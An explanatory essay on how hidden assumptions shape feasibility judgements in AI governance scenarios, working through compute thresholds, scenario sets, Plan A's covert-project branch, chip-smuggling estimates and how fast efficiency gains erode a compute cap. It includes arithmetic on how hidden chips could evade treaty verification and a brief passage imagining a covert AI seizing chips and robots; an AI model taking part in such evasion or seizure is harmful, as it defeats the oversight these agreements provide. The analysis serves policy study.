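# Unstated Assumptions in AI Governance Scenarios and What They Do to Judgements of Feasibility

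## What are AI governance scenarios, and what do they take as given?

AI governance is the set of laws, agreements, standards and company rules that people use to try to steer how artificial intelligence is built and used. Governments have tried few of its more ambitious measures. For example, no group of states has yet run a treaty that limits the training of AI systems, so analysts can't observe how well such a treaty works. Instead, they describe one or more possible futures and ask what the measure would do there. A scenario model is a narrative, a set of contrasting futures or a mathematical model used to judge what a policy would do.

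One reason to use scenarios is that prediction has gone badly. Convergence Analysis, a research group, points out that AI experts disagree widely about where the technology is heading, and that forecasters have done little better. One analysis of a 2019 tournament on AI progress found that the crowd only narrowly beat chance, though a second analysis, of different questions, was more favourable. Planners can hedge by testing a strategy against several plausible futures. Ideally the strategy would work in all of them, but a real one will probably work in some and fail in others, so someone still has to forecast which futures are more likely.

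Some studies compare contrasting futures. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British officials, has five, ranging from a slowdown in AI progress to a runaway acceleration. Other studies follow a single timeline in detail. Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like" (2021) traces one course of events through growth in computing, better algorithms and the incentives of institutions. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, drew on it for its own scenarios. A single timeline can show how one event leads to another, but not what would happen if an early event turned out differently.

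Game-theoretic models leave out most of the narrative. The modeller specifies the players and their possible moves, assumes how much each player gains or loses from every combination of moves, then works out what they would choose if each did the best it could for itself. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has published such a model of cheating on an AI agreement. Technical feasibility assessments are narrower and cover only whether something is physically possible. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, projected that training runs of up to 10²⁹ arithmetic operations will probably be feasible by 2030 if power supply, chip manufacturing and data keep growing. The Centre for Future Generations uses that figure as an upper bound. Anyone who wants to cap training runs needs a projection like this, although it covers only the training runs and not the rules that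 would limit them.

### Compute, chips and thresholds

Many of these studies focus on compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Training means repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The Centre for Future Generations treats Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest run completed in 2024, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

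The H100, a chip made by Nvidia, performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations (FLOP) a second. Other chips are faster or slower, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same processing power. A chip twice as fast counts as 2 H100e. Chips are idle much of the time while data reaches them. If they average 40% of top speed, one H100e performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, and a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 29 million chip-days, or 290 days on 100,000 H100e.

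A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. Such thresholds appeal to regulators because a company can estimate how many FLOP a training run will use before it starts, but learns what the model can do only later. In one story from the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the United States and China agree to ban open-source models (which anybody can download and alter) trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP.

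### How "feasible if" becomes "feasible"

An invented example shows how a conclusion can lose the assumption it depends on. Two countries agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without a licence, and an analyst wants to know whether a company could break the rule in secret. The countries hold 2 million H100e between them, and customs records suggest that 1% of these, or 20,000, are outside any registered data centre. At the rate worked out above, 20,000 chips would need about 1,450 days to reach the threshold. Four years is long enough for somebody to notice, so the analyst concludes that the rule is feasible if no more than about 1% of chips go unregistered. The study's summary leaves out that condition. A minister's briefing then calls the rule feasible, without the condition that the minister would need to check.

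The 1% is an exogenous assumption, which means that the analyst set it outside the model and nothing in the model can change it. The 1,450 days is an endogenous variable, which means that the model calculates it, so a policy in the model can change it. For example, lowering the threshold reduces the number of days.

In practice, though, the licence rule gives people a new reason to hide chips. If the hidden share rises to 10%, that is 200,000 hidden chips, enough to reach the threshold in about 145 days. The analyst's figure applied to a world without the rule, and the model could not account for how the rule changed it.

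An implicit assumption is one that the conclusion depends on but the study does not state, or states without testing. Besides the 1%, the example assumes that four years is long enough for inspectors to notice, that somebody will act when they do, and that 10²⁷ FLOP will yield roughly the same capability in the fourth year as in the first.

How an assumption is presented affects how easily readers can check it. If the analyst had printed results for hidden shares of 1%, 5% and 10%, the assumption would be stated and varied, and readers could see where the conclusion stops holding. If the analyst had printed only the 1% and its result, the assumption would be stated but fixed, though a sceptical reader could still redo the calculation with another number. When an assumption is unstated, readers have to work backwards from the conclusion to find what must be true for it to hold, which takes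 time and some knowledge of the field, and most readers of a policy summary have neither.

The word "feasible" is also ambiguous. A measure is technically feasible if the tools for it exist and work. It is politically feasible if the people who would have to adopt it would do so, and institutionally feasible if some body has the legal authority, staff, expertise and procedures to carry it out. In Diplomacy, a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, one proposal meets all three kinds of obstacle. In February 2029 a fictional American developer, EthosAI, urges Washington and Beijing to ban models above a certain capability, including those that companies use only internally. The hardware that would let each side check the other's compliance is not ready. The president's advisers are split between those who fear the AI systems and those who fear China, a disagreement that better hardware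 alone would not resolve. Talks about a new inspectorate, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), have gone slowly. The two leaders settle for a ban on releasing more capable models, which companies may still develop in private.

### AI Scenarios 2030

The Government Office for Science built its scenarios from six "critical uncertainties" that it considers both influential and highly uncertain: AI capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. Each has a scale from 1 to 5 between two extremes that the Office finds plausible for 2030. Take-Off, for instance, scores 5 on capability and 1 on global cooperation, while Augmented Growth scores 3 and 5. The first edition, drawn up in 2023, had five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, arrived at 13, and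 had experts vote for a final five. For the 2026 edition, the Office kept most of that framework but separated labour displacement from adoption and rewrote the evidence and the stories.

The Office states these six factors and varies them across the five scenarios. It deliberately left UK government policy out of all five, because a scenario that already included the government's response could not be used to test that response. Foreign governments do act in the scenarios. In Take-Off, for example, the leading American companies have merged into a public-private partnership that controls access to the best systems.

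An annex adds conditions that are easier to miss. For the scenarios with higher adoption and displacement, the Office assumes some combination of the following: the total computing power of the world's AI chips keeps growing exponentially, pre-training (the first, broad stage of training) keeps getting exponentially more compute-efficient, and an AI system does a given job for much less than a human costs. Britain must also keep its access to the models. In every scenario, the Office also assumes that regulation, redistribution or public backlash has not stopped the process. It calls the conditions highly uncertain and recommends further modelling. They are still stated but fixed, because the set has no version of Transformation Economy, for example, in which one of them fails.

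Suppose an official uses Transformation Economy to test a British rule that a human must approve certain decisions. Adoption in that scenario is scored 5 out of 5, on the condition that regulation has not held it back. If the rule does hold adoption back, adoption will be lower, and so perhaps will the unemployment that the official set out to plan for. The Office seems aware of this, because its guidance has users ask whether their proposal makes some scenarios more likely. But users have to work out the answer themselves, and the scores don't change to reflect it.

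A variable in one study can also become an assumption when another organisation adapts the study. According to the Government Office for Science, the Department of Health and Social Care treated high AI capability as a baseline instead of a variable when it adapted the scenarios for its own planning, because its strategic question was how the health system uses advanced AI, not whether such AI will exist. It used Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and left out the two scenarios in which progress slows. That is a defensible choice for a health ministry, but a plan that holds up "across all scenarios" in the department's exercise has held up only across three futures with advanced AI. Someone who reads only the conclusion could easily think the result is stronger than it is.

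### The Centre for Future Generations' five futures

The Centre for Future Generations begins each of its five scenarios with a list of baseline assumptions, and each scenario then splits into two endings. Its description of the method also gives the annual growth rate of the largest training run in each scenario, before a gradual slowdown that the Centre sets separately.

| Scenario | Some of the printed assumptions | Starting growth in training compute, per year |
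|---|---|---|
| Plateau | More compute brings sharply diminishing returns; private funding dries up | 2.5× |
| Big AI | The US keeps control of critical chip supply chains; open-source AI faces strict limits | 3× |
| Diplomacy | A publicised incident leads to international action and shared verification frameworks | 3.25× |
| Arms race | Nobody can reliably prove who is training advanced models, or where | 3.25× |
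| Take-off | Governments back their leading developers; safety testing takes a back seat | 3.5× |

Small differences in the growth rate compound. Five years at 2.5× a year multiplies the size of the largest run by about 98, while five years at 3.5× multiplies it by about 525. These figures leave out the slowdown, which would widen the gap.

Diplomacy and Arms race start from the same growth rate, so they differ mostly in their politics. In Arms race, China proposes a bilateral pause on military AI in July 2028. Washington refuses because it considers any deal meaningless without reliable verification (a means for each side to check that the other keeps the agreement). In the happier ending of Diplomacy, the US, the EU, China and dozens of other countries sign a treaty in 2031 that licenses advanced AI systems, with audits and on-site inspections. The Centre put opposite assumptions about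 verification at the top of the two pages, so the pair is better evidence of how much the success of international limits on AI depends on verification than of whether such limits can work.

The stories do not follow mechanically from their starting assumptions. In one ending of Arms race, governments build the means of verification that were absent at the start. A nuclear standoff pushes the two powers into accepting outside auditors at data centres and chip factories, and each later crisis gives the auditors more authority. In the gloomier ending of Diplomacy, negotiators still doubt in the early 2030s that the hardware checks would withstand tampering, despite the shared frameworks assumed in the baseline.

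Diplomacy's list of baseline assumptions omits some of what the treaty needs. The licensing regime depends on the IAEA, a nuclear inspectorate, which expands to enforce AI standards because there is little time to set up a new body. None of the assumptions covers whether the agency could recruit the people or get the legal powers to do this.

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 parameters for its scenarios and cut them to nine, each phrased as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. One of the nine is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, establish a binding framework that restricts AI models above some threshold. Because such an agreement is an input to the scenarios, they can help a reader think about what would follow from it, but they cannot show that it is feasible. The Centre classed relief from chip supply constraints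 as an "upstream" driver, meaning that it acts through other factors, and left it out of the nine.

The team then discarded combinations that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and each deletion is also an assumption. It removed an arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments would probably not treat AI as a security priority without the rapid gains such research brings. It also removed the combination of powerful open-weight models (ones whose trained parameters are public) and no large-scale misuse. The Centre says it did not consider this combination unlikely, but thought misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. Testing a ban on open-weight releases against the remaining scenarios therefore favours the ban. The final narratives reduce this bias somewhat, since one ending of Big AI has open European models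 giving users a useful alternative to the American giants.

Neither the Centre nor the British Office assigns probabilities to its scenarios, so we can't infer how likely a measure is to work from the fact that it works in the Diplomacy scenario.

### Strategic parameters, and why something has to stay fixed

Legal scholar Matthijs Maas gave the field the term "strategic parameters" for the assumptions that matter most. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, published by the Institute for Law & AI and quoted by Convergence Analysis, defines them as "features of the world that significantly determine the strategic nature" of the governance problem. They determine which interventions are appropriate, necessary or viable, and people who disagree about them reach different theories of what to do. Commonly cited parameters are how soon transformative AI arrives, how abruptly it takes off, and how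 hard it is to make such systems do what their developers intend. The institute's companion review, *Advanced AI Governance*, groups the parameters into technical, deployment and governance ones.

The term is useful because many policy disputes stem from different underlying assumptions. Two people who disagree about a pause on training may agree about nearly everything a pause would do, and differ only over whether dangerous systems are three years away or thirty. In *Strategic perspectives on long-term AI governance*, Maas (2022) set out to explore 15 perspectives in the field, each with distinct assumptions about the key parameters.

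Convergence Analysis adds that a parameter that is fixed for one actor might be one that another can change. For example, a British health official has to take American export controls on chips as given, while the US president can change them. Whether a study can reasonably treat a value as exogenous therefore depends on whose policy it examines, and adapting it for another government may require freeing some values and fixing others.

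Nobody can let every assumption vary. Hua and Belfield, who studied whether EU competition law would remain enforceable as AI develops, used only a handful of parameters and still faced 486 combinations, by Convergence Analysis's count. They looked at each parameter separately instead, so they could not see effects that appear only when two change together. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 parameters, which yield 15,116,544 distinct scenarios, and used an expert survey and a computer method to pick out four. Even if a model could run every combination, someone outside it would still have to choose the parameters.

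So an exogenous assumption is not a defect in itself. An engineer designing a bridge can reasonably hold gravity fixed. The assumption becomes a problem when the measure under study would itself change the fixed value, as the licence rule changed the share of hidden chips, or when another plausible value would reverse the conclusion. Addressing the first problem requires thinking about how people will respond to the rule. For the second, analysts can try other values, which is called sensitivity analysis.

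## How much depends on the assumed supply of chips?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. It describes year by year how the United States and China could reach a verified agreement that delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation to the two governments, not a prediction, and considers it plausible enough to aim for.

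*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the plan, explains how the agreement would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is possible because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. They track down existing chips and move them to data centres that the other side can inspect. Companies may then train better models, up to a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

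Like the licence rule, the agreement could fail if somebody hides enough chips. Assessing the agreement therefore required an estimate of how far a covert project (AI development hidden from the other parties) could get. That estimate depends on how many chips the project has and how many everybody else has.

### The covert-project argument

One branch of the story follows a Chinese covert project, and a reader was baffled that it takes about 14 years to do what should be about one year of work. The pause takes effect in early 2030. In the version where nobody slows down, superintelligence arrives in 2031, so the project should have about a year of work left when the pause begins. By the reader's account, it finishes in about 2044.

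An author at the AI Futures Project said that the hidden project's progress is limited because it has so few chips, and compute is a key driver of AI progress. The branch gives the project about 500,000 H100 equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of those go to AI research. The author said that some better methods will leak from declared developers to the hidden project. To limit this, the plan has declared AI improve mainly through extra chips instead of better algorithms. The author expects that by 2040 new verification technology will have made both sides very confident that no covert project exists.

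The hidden project has 500,000 of the world's 200 million chips, or 0.25% of the world's compute. Declared researchers have 100 million chips, about 200 times as many as the hidden project.

The result changes if the calculation uses a stock that already exists. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling into China, equates 660,000 H100e with roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. The same hidden project of 500,000 H100e would have 2.3% of that stock. If half of the stock again goes to research, the project would be equivalent to 4.5% of research compute, and declared researchers would have only 22 times as much compute as the project.

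Both calculations use H100 equivalents (H100e), which Epoch AI defines by 8-bit operations per second (arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits). The choice of 8-bit arithmetic hardly matters here, because the ratio of Nvidia's recent chips to an H100 is about the same in 16-bit arithmetic. Confusing H100e with physical chips would matter more, since Epoch AI's 660,000 H100e corresponds to only about 466,000 chips.

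The two results differ because of growth in the chip stock. The stock would have to grow about 2.1-fold a year to get from 22 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 200 million three years later. At 1.5-fold a year it would reach only 74 million, and the hidden project would have 0.7% of it. A commenter on the announcement asked how sensitive the scenario is to this kind of slowdown, and listed power supply, memory, chip packaging, factory capacity and a slump in investment as possible causes. One author answered that the bottlenecks are real but not severe enough to prevent the assumed growth, and that a slump is possible but not what the group expects. That may well be right, but it is a reason to accept the assumed growth rate and doesn't show what happens to the plan at a lower one.

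### Grow the supply or dismantle it?

A hidden stock of fixed size matters less as the declared stock grows. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, uses growth rates from the plan's supplement to calculate that total compute rises about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If 200 million H100e becomes 20 billion, then 500,000 hidden H100e is 0.0025% of the total. If the parties instead destroyed 99% of the 200 million, the same hidden stock would equal a quarter of the remainder.

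A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement proposed something close to this second course. China, the US and its allies would destroy a large part of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories, then disperse the teams who know how to make them. The commenter expected that if the agreement later collapsed, the world would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train advanced AI again. Governments could also police such an agreement more easily than one on algorithms, because factories are physical objects.

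An author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about hidden chips. A covert project with 100,000 chips gives its owner little strategic advantage in Plan A, but might give a lot in a world without a chip industry. By 2040 its researchers could have improved their algorithms by a factor of 10 or 100 and be a few years from automating AI research, while negotiations over how to restart legal AI development drag on. The author did not think the group's models clearly favoured either course.

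The commenter was less worried about covert projects. Governments that had just destroyed their own chip industry would have shown they were serious, so anyone caught cheating could expect to be bombed, and the commenter put the chance that spies would find the project above 70%. The commenter also believed that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, most of a stock hidden in 2030 would have failed by 2035, long before the branch's covert project finishes. The commenter wasn't sure whether the branch accounts for this.

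The commenter also argued that Plan A is the more vulnerable of the two. A covert project that built a smarter AI than anyone else's could use it to seize part of the enormous declared stock of chips, along with the robots and drones produced by the plan's booming economy. In a world with few computers and robots, there would be much less to seize. This is a good objection to relying on shares of compute, because a hidden project with 0.0025% of the world's compute looks negligible only if it cannot seize the rest.

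Growth in declared compute also protects the parties less than one might expect from the percentages, because the agreement caps what declared developers may build. Even with a thousand times the chips, they must stop at the level of the best human experts, while the covert project can go further. Their extra compute helps to the extent that many capped systems can find or resist one uncapped system.

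Forethought's criticism concerns what happens if the agreement breaks down. The plan is meant to avert an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI, and the improved systems do the same, faster and faster. Davidson cites the plan's estimate that every tenfold increase in compute makes this process about five times faster. A hundredfold increase by 2033 would then make it 25 times faster, and the ten-thousandfold increase by 2040 about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033, or a day in 2040. He compares the new chips to dry tinder stacked up by people trying to control a fire. The plan acknowledges the problem and relies on each side's ability to destroy the other's data centres.

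Davidson leans towards starting with a ban on new chip factories and additional compute, and letting AI improve slowly through better software, but he is unsure whether this is the safer course. He concedes two drawbacks. Software is more likely than hardware to leak to covert projects, although developers could favour methods that work only at large scale or on specialised chips. Larger models that reason in readable text are also probably safer than smaller ones that reason in a form people can't read. He still leans towards restriction because it is easier to reverse. Governments can add chips later, but will be very reluctant to destroy millions they have already built.

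One commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement proposed an intermediate approach that would keep much of Plan A but restrict the supply of chips instead of algorithmic progress. The commenter thought that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years by itself. Someone replied that it was one of about five plans that can compete with Plan A. Another commenter pointed out that if AI development stops while factories keep expanding and chips keep improving, the eventual restart will be faster and more dangerous.

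All of these proposals depend on how quickly somebody could rebuild the chip industry. A commenter who favoured hardware bans suggested judging this by China's attempt, begun around 2019, to make its own extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. According to a Reuters report relayed in the discussion, a team that included former engineers of the Dutch manufacturer ASML completed a prototype in 2025, and the government wants working chips by 2028. That would be nearly a decade with state money and experienced staff, so the low end of 10 to 20 years seems reasonable. China could buy parts from existing suppliers, which would be harder after a dismantling, but a country rebuilding the industry would know exactly what it was aiming for.

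### How many chips could somebody hide?

Smuggling offers some evidence on the size of a hidden stock. The US has banned exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s there by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the AI compute in China, and about as much as xAI had at the time.

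The researchers made two estimates and blended them. One starts from chips that left the legal supply chain. Allegations in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 add up to about 282,000 H100e, almost nine-tenths of it from two cases. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, appears to have about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. The researchers reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling.

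The second adjustment is the weak point, because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI used a median of 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range from 10% to 80%, though a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. If 150,000 H100e from the known cases really arrived, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1.5 million at 10%. This method gave a median of 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

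The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 the researchers assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. They added an allowance for chips that buyers import without a dealer. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The researchers combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from both distributions. They note that this narrows the interval, which is why the upper end of the combined estimate is 1.6 million, while that of the resale estimate is 2.3 million. Averaging makes sense if the errors are independent, but both methods rely partly on the same press reports and may count some of the same chips, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the headline range.

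Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI cites one from the newsletter ChinaTalk of 452,000 H100e, with an interval from 194,000 to 1.3 million. Both ChinaTalk and Epoch AI drew on an earlier estimate for 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, so the three are not independent. CNAS (2025) also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The quantities on offer implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's median for everything smuggled in 2024 is of the same order, at 159,000 H100e, though it covers a year's imports rather than goods on sale at one moment.

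The 500,000 H100e in the covert-project branch is therefore less than smugglers had probably moved by the end of 2025, with no treaty in prospect. It is also below the median in the group's own fuller analysis, which considers a competent Chinese effort that begins a year before the deal. That median is about 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that somebody discovers the project, and the 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. Astral Codex Ten uses 1.5%, the share of chips that the parties fail to trace, which would be 3 million H100e out of 200 million.

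Smuggling is an imperfect guide to a covert project, however. The smuggled chips went to many buyers, and a government would have to gather them in one place without anyone noticing. American prosecutors already know about some of the chips. The estimate also leaves out computing that Chinese customers rent abroad, and chips that China makes or imports legally, which its government could hide before an agreement began. It covers only China, while an agreement would have to prevent cheating by the US as well.

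### What holds at 1.6 million?

The table shows how large a hidden stock would be relative to the declared one, using the branch's figure and the median and top of Epoch AI's range.

| Declared stock (H100e) | 500,000 hidden | 660,000 hidden | 1.6 million hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion (after hundredfold growth) | 0.0025% | 0.0033% | 0.008% |
| 200 million (start of 2029 in the scenario) | 0.25% | 0.33% | 0.8% |
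| 22 million (end of 2025) | 2.3% | 3% | 7.3% |
| 2 million (after destroying 99% of 200 million) | 25% | 33% | 80% |

A covert project would still have far less compute than declared developers. Even with 1.6 million hidden H100e, declared researchers in 2029 would have about 60 times as much. With the 2025 stock, they would have about seven times as much, which is still a clear lead but a much weaker reason to expect a delay of more than a decade.

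The finishing date is less secure. Forethought reports that ten times the compute gives five times the speed. If that also holds for the covert project, 1.6 million H100e would make it about 2.3 times as fast as 500,000 would, and it would need about six years instead of 14. It would then finish in 2036, four years before the agreement is due to end. About 800,000 H100e, well within Epoch AI's range, would be enough for it to finish in 2040.

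Neither group makes this rough calculation, and it conflicts with the plan's own estimate, as reported in Astral Codex Ten, that a project with the missing 1.5% of compute would still need more than a decade. The rule gives about four years for 3 million H100e. Perhaps the rule holds only once AI systems do most of the research, and extra chips help less before that. Either way, the claim that a covert project comes too late to matter depends on how much extra chips would speed it up, which the number of hidden chips doesn't determine.

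The critics' plan to dismantle the supply chain works poorly if the number of hidden chips is at the top of the range and those chips keep working. A country with 1.6 million hidden chips would have nearly as much compute as everyone else combined, so the plan needs either a thorough search first or chips that wear out as quickly as the critics expect.

Fixed compute thresholds do even worse, because a small share of the world's compute can be enough to break them. At the rate used for the licence rule, 1.6 million H100e could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 18 days, and 500,000 could do it in 58. Even 290,000, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, could do it in about 100 days if the owner could link the chips together.

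All of these results treat the hidden stock as a fixed number of chips, but it might grow with the world's stock. Smuggled chips were about 3% of the total at the end of 2025, and the same share of 200 million would be 6 million. At the top of the range, the share is 7.3%, or about 14.5 million H100e in 2029, and declared researchers would again have only seven times as much. Growth before the agreement would then give no protection, because the hidden stock would grow just as fast. Epoch AI's medians partly support this, with smuggling rising from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. But part of the increase came from tighter export controls, which made smuggling more profitable, and investigators have since broken up several large operations. A fixed number is more reasonable after the agreement starts than before it, because inspectors in the chip factories would make new chips harder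 to divert.

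## How much depends on how fast training gets cheaper?

Hidden chips become more dangerous over time even if nobody adds to them, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If training efficiency (the capability that a given amount of training compute produces) triples every year, a system that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today will take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in four years, since 3⁴ is 81.

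In the invented licence example, a company needed about 1,450 days to train a system at the threshold with 20,000 unregistered chips. With efficiency tripling every year, the company could wait four years and then train the same system in about 18 days. It could even use registered chips, because the run would then be far below the threshold and need no licence.

Regulators could keep lowering the threshold. If training efficiency tripled every year, they would have to divide the threshold by 100 roughly every four years, and each reduction would bring smaller developers and smaller groups of chips under the rules. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, warns that acquiring chips outside an agreement, for example by taking them in transit, gets easier when a violator needs fewer of them, though tracking does not fail completely at any particular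 number.

### How long would a cap hold?

A short formula shows how much the rate of improvement matters. It is illustrative arithmetic, not a published result. Suppose an agreement forbids systems above a certain capability, and training one takes C FLOP today. If training efficiency rises by a factor of g every year, then after t years the same system takes C / gᵗ. A covert project has H hidden chips, each delivering k FLOP a year, so it can perform H × k FLOP a year. Count the cap as broken once a year of hidden computing is enough to train the forbidden system. That happens at the time T when C / gᵀ = H × k, which rearranges to:

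T = ln(C / (H × k)) / ln g

In this example, C is 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly the largest training run that Epoch AI expects to be feasible by 2030. H is 100,000 chips, a fifth of the stock in Plan A's covert-project branch. k is about 1.26 × 10²² FLOP a year, the output of an H100 running at 40% of its top speed. The hidden chips together perform about 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year, so they would need about 79 years to train the forbidden system with today's methods. T is the time that efficiency gains take to cut those 79 years to one. The cap holds for about 4.0 years if g = 3 and about 10.8 years if g = 1.5.

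The number of hidden chips has a limited effect on how long the cap holds, because that time depends on the logarithm of the number. If inspectors found half of the hidden chips, the cap would hold for about seven months longer at g = 3 and 20 months longer at g = 1.5. To make it hold for ten years at g = 3, they would have to find all but about 130 of the 100,000.

The formula assumes that nobody discovers the project, that the owner can link the chips together, and that every improvement reaches the project as soon as anyone makes it. It also leaves out the training time, so the system would appear about a year after T, when the training run ends. The value of C is a guess, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need.

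### Why estimates run from 3 to 60

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that better algorithms halve the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a gain of nearly 3x a year. Pooling the ten versions of its statistical model that predicted best gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with a 95% interval from 1.5 months (a 256x yearly gain) to 17.6 months (1.6x). Across that interval, with the other inputs unchanged, the cap in the example could hold for anywhere from less than ten months to more than nine years.

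Epoch AI published a higher figure in December 2025, about 6x a year, again with wide uncertainty. In the same month, the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, estimated catch-up progress at 16x to 60x a year. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute developers need to reproduce a capability somebody has already reached. The cap would hold for about 2.4 years at 6x and about one year at 60x.

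A follower can copy methods the leader has already tested, or train on the leader's outputs, which would explain why catching up gets cheaper faster than pre-training alone does. The catch-up rate is probably the right one for a covert project that wants to match a system its rivals already have. An agreement against superintelligence is meant to stop something nobody has built, so a project violating it would have no leader to copy. That is a reason to use the lower figures, although analysts have measured those on existing capabilities too.

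All of these figures also assume a steady rate, which may be wrong. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain over a decade, at least 290 times the gain that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) could at first account for. The paper's explanation is that the gain depends on the size of the training run. At 10¹⁶ FLOP (about 25 seconds of work for one H100), algorithmic progress over the decade might amount to only 20-fold, or 1.35x a year, while large runs gained far more.

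Most of that progress also came from very few changes. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, replaced LSTMs, an older design that processes text one word at a time. That change accounts for 72% of the measured gains at 2023 levels of compute, on a logarithmic scale. Much of the rest came from dividing compute better between making models larger and training them on more text. If future progress is as uneven, a cap could hold for years longer than the formula predicts and then fail in a single month. In the example, one discovery that made training 79 times cheaper would be enough to make the cap fail.

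Scale-dependence is less reassuring about covert projects than it looks, because a large one would still get most of the gains available only to large runs. With 100,000 hidden chips, it could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, larger than any completed in 2024, in under ten months. A group with a few dozen chips would gain much less.

### Would the gains continue during a pause?

The formula treats g as independent of the pause, but a pause would affect the people and machines that produce the gains. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, many methods of slowing AI reduce the compute that companies use to develop frontier models and let them use it to serve customers or do safety research instead. Researchers would then have fewer chips for the experiments that reveal better training methods. If the biggest gains appear only in large runs, a ban on large runs would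 also make those gains harder to find.

If American companies paused, Chinese developers would have less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them six to seven months behind American developers, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. Chinese companies reuse efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, train on the outputs of American models, and pick up ideas from blog posts and gossip. They would lose much of this if American companies stopped, so a catch-up rate measured during a race would be too high to apply to a pause.

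*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this effect mathematically. A follower six months behind advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion shrinks as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. In Gan's example, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, so when the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. Gan set the model to reproduce the six and 12 months, which come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the 81% follows from the model, so none of these figures measures how Chinese companies actually progress.

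There are also reasons to expect g to stay high. A cap on compute could push talented researchers towards efficiency, because companies could compete only by using their compute better. Existing models can help them. Developers would also start the pause with a backlog of published improvements they had not yet adopted. A government running a covert project would have a strong reason to fund efficiency research, which it could hide from inspectors.

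How long the cap holds also depends on when the slowdown begins. If g fell from 3 to 1.5 on the first day of the pause, the cap in the example would hold for 10.8 years. If g stayed at 3 for two years before falling, efficiency would already have risen ninefold and the cap would hold for only about 7.4 years. A study that uses today's rate throughout is therefore too pessimistic if the pause works as intended, but one that uses the lower rate from the first day is too optimistic.

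In Gan's model, the follower's progress responds to the pause, but installed compute doubles every six months whether or not anyone is pausing. A secret project that starts later therefore has more chips, and the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years. Each country then has less time to respond to cheating and must spend more on monitoring to deter it. With Gan's illustrative values, both governments gain enough to keep cooperating only until about month 19. A pause that also stopped chip production would slow or stop the fall in catch-up time.

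### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper that proposes such a pause. They call it hardwired because the limits are in the chips themselves. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, told the science magazine Nautilus that manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These chips could run a trained model to get answers from it, but would lack some of the operations that training requires. Some might have a single approved model built into their circuits.

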